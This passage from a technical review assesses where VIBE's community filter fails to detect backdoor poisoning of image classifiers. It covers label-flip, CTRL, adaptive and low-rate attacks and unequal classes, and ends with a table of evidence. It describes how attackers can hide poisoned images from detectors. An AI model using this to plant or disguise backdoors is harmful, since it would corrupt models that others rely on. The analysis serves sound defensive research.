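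The challenge from Qi and colleagues also concerns a classifier's features, whereas VIBE's filter uses self-supervised ones. In the earlier GSSD tests, images from both attacks stayed in dense regions of their original classes. A clean-label attack with the same aim would be more relevant, but the VIBE paper doesn't include one.

### Labels changed, images untouched

The community filter cannot detect FLIP, the attack from *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, because FLIP corrupts only labels and the filter uses labels only to count the classes. The filter would return the same result as on a clean dataset, apart from random variation between runs. This follows directly from the algorithm and needs no experiment.

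A defender can still compare the labels with the images. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested two detectors in several feature spaces on CIFAR-10 after FLIP had changed 1,500 labels, or 3%. In one version, which mostly relabelled dogs as cats, the trained model classified 94.7% of triggered dogs as cats. One detector measures how many of an image's nearest neighbours have a different label. The other, Activation Clustering, looks for a small group within a class without comparing an image's label with its neighbours' labels.

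| Source of the features | AUC, neighbour labels | AUC, Activation Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the poisoned labels | 54.6% | 90.3% |
| DINOv2, frozen | 96.7% | 12.2% |
| Classifier trained on clean labels | 99.5% | – |

The neighbour check barely beat guessing in the poisoned classifier's features, because that classifier had learned to fit the false labels. It worked well in DINOv2's features, which the labels had never influenced. Activation Clustering worked better in the classifier's features than in DINOv2's. DINOv2 was not trained to separate the relabelled dogs from other images, so splitting the "cat" class in its features gave two groups of almost equal size that had little to do with the poison.

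Of these tests, Activation Clustering on DINOv2 features is the closest to the community filter. Both look for a group without checking labels, and both do so in a feature space learned without labels. Its failure therefore supports what the algorithm implies, but doesn't mean that VIBE as a whole would fail, because VIBE also corrects labels. The VIBE paper has no test of a label-only attack.

Similar classes make label checks harder. Dey and Islam found 265 dogs for which at least half of the nearest neighbours were cats. The equivalent count for trucks and deer was zero. They then deleted images that fitted another class better than their own and retrained the model. This cut the success rate of the truck-to-deer attack from 99.7% to 0.2%, but that of the dog-to-cat attack only from 94.7% to 24.3%. A model trained on clean labels already mistakes 6.1% of triggered dogs for cats, so part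 of the remaining 24.3% is ordinary error.

### Features that the attacker has influenced

The filter measures distances in a network that trains on the poisoned images, so an attacker can try to corrupt the measurement. CTRL, an attack on self-supervised training, uses a trigger designed to influence how a contrastive method arranges images without labels. If triggered images end up among those of the target class, they won't form a distant community, and the label correction will also be based on misleading features.

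Sabolić and colleagues tested CTRL on CIFAR-10. They used SimCLR instead of VIBE's usual All4One to match the original attack. They repeated the test with MIMIC, a method meant to make pretraining resistant to backdoors. Logistic regression on the same features is the baseline without a defence.

| Pretraining | Defence | ACC | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | None (logistic regression) | 81.0% | 64.3% |
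| SimCLR | DBD | 51.4% | 30.6% |
| SimCLR | VIBE | 84.5% | 26.8% |
| SimCLR with MIMIC | None (logistic regression) | 61.9% | 7.7% |
| SimCLR with MIMIC | DBD | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| SimCLR with MIMIC | VIBE | 71.6% | 4.2% |

An ASR of 26.8% is far higher than VIBE's results on ordinary attacks. MIMIC reduced it to 4.2%, but VIBE's accuracy fell by 12.9 percentage points. The backdoor may have disappeared almost completely in that case. A model with 71.6% accuracy misclassifies 28.4% of images, and if those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 3.2% of images from other classes would be assigned to the target class even without a backdoor.

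MIMIC was the main reason the attack rarely succeeded, since the ASR was only 7.7% even without a defence. Sabolić and colleagues don't report what the filter removed in either test, so the results measure VIBE's overall performance, but not whether CTRL's images formed a community.

CTRL worked when Sabolić and colleagues stored the altered images as decimal numbers, but failed when they used the standard format, which rounds each pixel value to a whole number from 0 to 255. This version of CTRL may therefore be useless to an attacker who has to distribute ordinary image files, although a trigger that survives this rounding could still work. They couldn't reproduce another attack on self-supervised training at all.

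A defender could avoid training on poisoned images by downloading a trained network, but that network may contain a backdoor. Sabolić and colleagues advise using only trusted providers or robust pretraining. Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) showed the risk for speech in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*. They froze an audio encoder from a backdoored system and trained the other components on clean data. The emotion-recognition backdoor still succeeded 63.5% of the time, while the transcription backdoor failed completely.

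Fortier and colleagues also found that when a system had learned several tasks, its features grouped first by task and the trigger had only a secondary effect, so poisoned and clean recordings did not separate directly. These were poisoned-label attacks on audio, so the result doesn't carry over directly to VIBE, but it is a reason to recheck whether poisoned samples form a separate group whenever the type of network changes.

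### What the adaptive test of VIBE covers

Sabolić and colleagues also designed an attack with knowledge of VIBE. As in their test of GSSD, the trigger pulls the features of poisoned images towards the centre of the target class. On CIFAR-10, the attack had an ASR of 99.2% against an undefended network and 0.8% against VIBE, whose accuracy was 94.6%. (The main text of the paper gives 0.6% and 94.5%.)

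This too was a poisoned-label attack, though the paper does not call it one. It altered 10% of the training set, so a clean-label attacker would have had to poison the whole target class. Turner and colleagues found that a model trained this way fails on that class without the trigger, which would limit accuracy to 90%, but the undefended network reached 91.2%. Sabolić and colleagues also report that VIBE restored the poisoned images' actual classes, so the supplied labels must have been false.

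The restored labels also show that the filter kept many of these images, since VIBE can't relabel an image it has deleted. Their features must have stayed close enough to their original classes for the correction to work. The trigger therefore didn't move them into the target class, and VIBE defeated the attack by correcting their labels.

In an adaptive clean-label attack, the poisoned images already belong to the target class, so the attacker would want them to stay near that class in self-supervised features while still teaching the classifier to respond to the trigger. The VIBE paper doesn't test the filter against such an attack. This omission is more serious than the missing threshold tests, because readers could easily take the 0.8% to mean that the filter has withstood an informed attacker.

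### Data that do not fit the filter

The signal may weaken when few images are poisoned. Sabolić and colleagues report that VIBE works at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 20%, but they measured this on BadNets. They explain that clean labels are easier to recover when fewer labels are false. This advantage doesn't apply to clean-label attacks, where every label is already correct.

Small groups of poisoned images may be harder to separate from clean ones because the neighbour graph links each image to its 50 nearest neighbours. A poisoned image's links all stay inside its group only if those 50 neighbours are all poisoned. In a group of 1,250, this requires only the closest 4% of the other poisoned images to be nearer than any clean one. In a group of 75, it requires the closest 68%. A loose group of 1,250 could therefore form its own community, while an equally loose group of 75 would have many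 links to clean images and could merge with them.

It is unclear how often such small attacks work. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, poisoning 10% of the target class gave success rates of only 48.2% for SIG and 1.8% for the label-consistent attack. On CIFAR-10 that is 500 images. Lukas and Kerschbaum reached 98% with the same number using adversarial noise, though the networks and triggers differed. A defender who doesn't know which version of the attack to expect can't assume a small one is harmless.

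**Several poisoned classes.** The filter deletes at most one community. If one attacker alters airplanes and another alters ships, CIFAR-10 has two displaced groups, but the filter still looks for 11 communities. The two groups might be similar enough to share a community, and the filter could then delete both. Or cats and dogs might share a community, leaving one for each poisoned group. If both poisoned groups then lay beyond the threshold, the filter would delete only the more distant one.

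Repeating the filter until no community exceeds the threshold would be a simple remedy, but each extra round could also delete clean images. Sabolić and colleagues combined two attacks in one dataset, but only one of them was clean-label.

With more classes, the most distant clean community is likely to lie farther out. Suppose, for illustration, that the average distances of clean communities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The chance that at least one exceeds δ = 0.275 is then about 0.1% with ten communities and about 8% with 1,000. A defender could set δ for each dataset, but Sabolić and colleagues used one value throughout. Overall accuracy would hardly reveal the loss of a clean class, because losing one out of 1,000 lowers it by at most 0.1 percentage points.

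The filter could also fail if a clean class naturally lay farther out than the poisoned group, because it would delete that class and keep the poison. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) describe a similar problem for detectors that examine trained models in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. A class with unusually distinctive features can trigger a false alarm or hide the real target class. They propose suppressing each class's ordinary features before looking for an outlier, which requires some clean images.

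Detection can weaken when classes are unequal in size, and real datasets are rarely as evenly divided as CIFAR-10. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, tested several detectors on handwritten digits poisoned with BadNets, making one class larger than the other nine. Activation Clustering found 61.8% of the poisoned images when that class was twice as large, but only 0.1% when it was 200 times as large. ASSET, a newer detector, improved from 88.1% at a ratio of 2 to 97.5% at 10, then fell to 33.3% at 100 and 0.0% at 200.

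These experiments didn't include the community filter, but its algorithm suggests a similar weakness. At a ratio of 200, if the common digit has 6,000 images, each other digit has about 30. An image of a rare digit can then link to only 29 others in its class, so at least 21 of its 50 links must go to images outside the class. Because each rare class makes up only about 0.5% of the data, a filter that uses modularity with γ = 1 would merge two of them if more than about 0.5% of one's link ends lead to the other. Several rare digits could therefore share a community, and the filter would have to split the common digit to reach 11 communities. If the shared community lay beyond the deletion threshold, the filter could delete several classes at once.

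Lin and colleagues' detector adds random noise to each image and measures how much a trained model's prediction changes, since a trigger tends to keep the prediction stable. It does not use groups, but unlike VIBE, it needs a set of clean images to choose the cutoff.

### Clean groups that look like poison

Suppose 300 of the 5,000 airplane images have the same small logo in the corner. Either a photo agency or an attacker may have added it. If the files are identical in both cases, a detector that examines only the dataset must produce the same result for both, so it will be wrong in one of them.

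*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature without assumptions about the structure of natural data. Every detector therefore needs a further assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. VIBE's filter relies on the assumptions that clean-label poison forms the most distant group and that no clean group lies beyond the threshold.

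Sabolić and colleagues say that other defences that filter data before training can't tell poisoned images from difficult but correctly labelled ones. The same criticism applies to their own filter, which has no information about who altered an image or why. Checking the labels wouldn't separate the two, since images of a rare kind of airplane and poisoned images of airplanes would all be labelled "airplane".

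The mistake may not matter much for the logo. A model could learn to associate the agency's logo with airplanes just as it would learn a trigger, which is how the accidental birthday-cake backdoor in CLIP's data arose. Deleting the images would prevent this, no matter who added the logo.

Other rare groups are valuable. Suppose the 300 images show seaplanes, and the filter deletes them. About 60 of the 1,000 airplanes in the test set would also be seaplanes. Even if the model got all of them wrong, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.6 percentage points. The damage could be worse in medicine, where Lin and colleagues note that healthy samples may outnumber cancer cases by more than 1,000 to one. A defender should look at the community before deleting it, particularly if it contains only a few hundred images.

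### What hiding costs the attacker

These weaknesses matter less if avoiding the filter also weakens the attack, and Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that attackers face such a trade-off. They measured how well a defender with a few trusted images can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, and how much of the backdoor survives an attempt to repair the model. With five poisoned images, BadNets had an ASR of 69%, and the detector's AUC was 56%, barely better than guessing. With 20 images, the figures were 99% and 80%. Adding poisoned images also made the model harder to repair.

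They found no data-poisoning attack that both escaped detection and survived repair. Adversarial noise on ImageNet was almost undetectable, with an AUC of 55%, but repair with trusted images equal to 2.5% of the training set cut its ASR from 46% to 2%. An attack they designed to survive repair kept at least 35% of its success but was easy to detect.

This supports using several defences together. It supports the community filter less strongly, because Lukas and Kerschbaum tested finished models and mainly varied the number of poisoned images. An attack could hide its images from the filter and still leave a model that a defender could detect or repair. But the defender would need trusted images, which VIBE is designed to work without.

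FLIP offers a more direct test of hiding among natural neighbours. Dey and Islam restricted the attacker to truck images whose nearest neighbours were at least a tenth deer. The attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 1.7%, because hardly any trucks resemble deer. Between dogs and cats, the success rate fell gradually as the required share of neighbours rose.

For dogs and cats, an attacker who knew the defender's best check could also hide most of the relabelled images from it. Deleting the most suspicious 5% of images removed only 28.4% of the relabelled ones. But hiding them weakened the attack, which then succeeded less than 30% of the time even without a defence, compared with 94.7% when the attacker made no effort to hide. Dey and Islam describe their attacker as limited, so a more capable one might evade the check with a smaller loss of success.

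The decoy-shortcut study tested an attack whose altered images keep features close to those of clean ones. The attack had an ASR of 80.8%, but the network's clean accuracy was 75.58%, compared with 91.19% when the same network was trained on clean data. A loss of 15.6 percentage points would make most defenders suspicious.

The 75.58% accuracy may overstate how much accuracy falls when the attack is hidden. The attacker designs the trigger while training a substitute network for just ten epochs, and the study doesn't make clear whether the figure comes from that network or from normal training afterwards. Another attack in the same experiments, which did not try to match features, had 88.2% accuracy on a ResNet-18, where undefended networks in the study average 94.5%. Short training could explain part of both gaps. The altered images don't prevent a model from being accurate, because the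 study's own defence, a side branch that absorbs the backdoor and is then thrown away, reached 90.0% accuracy against the feature-matching attack and cut its ASR to 1.9%. The decoy-shortcut study attributes the defence's success partly to the disguise failing to carry over to a newly trained network.

An attacker who hides poisoned images from the filter may also weaken the attack on VIBE's classifier, because the classifier starts from the same self-supervised network that the filter uses. If that network still places an altered airplane among clean airplanes, the classifier should recognise it easily and so learn little about the trigger from it.

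This argument has limits. VIBE keeps adjusting the network during training, so the features can change. A trigger like Narcissus's does not need to make images hard to recognise. A defender who used only the filter and then trained an ordinary classifier from scratch would also lose the benefit. Testing a clean-label attack designed to keep its images near their class, with and without the filter, would show how large the drawback is.

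### Conditions and evidence

The last column separates what researchers have tested from what follows from the algorithm. Results for VIBE as a whole do not show the effect of the filter alone. The table leaves out images that lie inside another class's part of the manifold, which a filter that ignores labels would also keep.

| Condition | Expected effect on the filter | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
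| Small patch, correct labels | Keeps the poison | Follows from the algorithm; Lukas and Kerschbaum reached 60% ASR with such an attack |
| Natural-looking alteration | Probably keeps the poison | Not tested in the VIBE paper |
| Attacker picks unusual images | May find no group to delete | Follows from the algorithm |
| Attack on latent separability, false labels | Keeps the images for label correction | Tested on VIBE: 8.6% and 9.0% ASR |
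| Only labels changed | Same result as on clean data | Follows from the algorithm; Dey and Islam found that a similar detector failed |
| Attack on self-supervised training | Poison may join the target class | Tested on VIBE: 26.8% ASR, or 4.2% with robust pretraining and lower accuracy |
| Adaptive attack, false labels | Keeps the images for label correction | Tested on VIBE: 0.8% ASR |
| Adaptive attack, correct labels | Unknown | Not tested in the VIBE paper |
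| Few poisoned images | Poison may merge with clean images | Follows from the algorithm; VIBE's tests of low rates used BadNets |
| Several poisoned classes | Deletes one community at most | Follows from the algorithm |
| Many classes | More likely to delete a clean class | Follows from the algorithm if δ stays fixed |
| Very unequal classes | May merge or delete rare classes | Follows from the algorithm; Lin and colleagues found that other detectors failed |
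| Rare but distinctive clean images | Deletes them if they are the most distant group and lie beyond δ | Follows from the algorithm and the argument of Khaddaj and colleagues |
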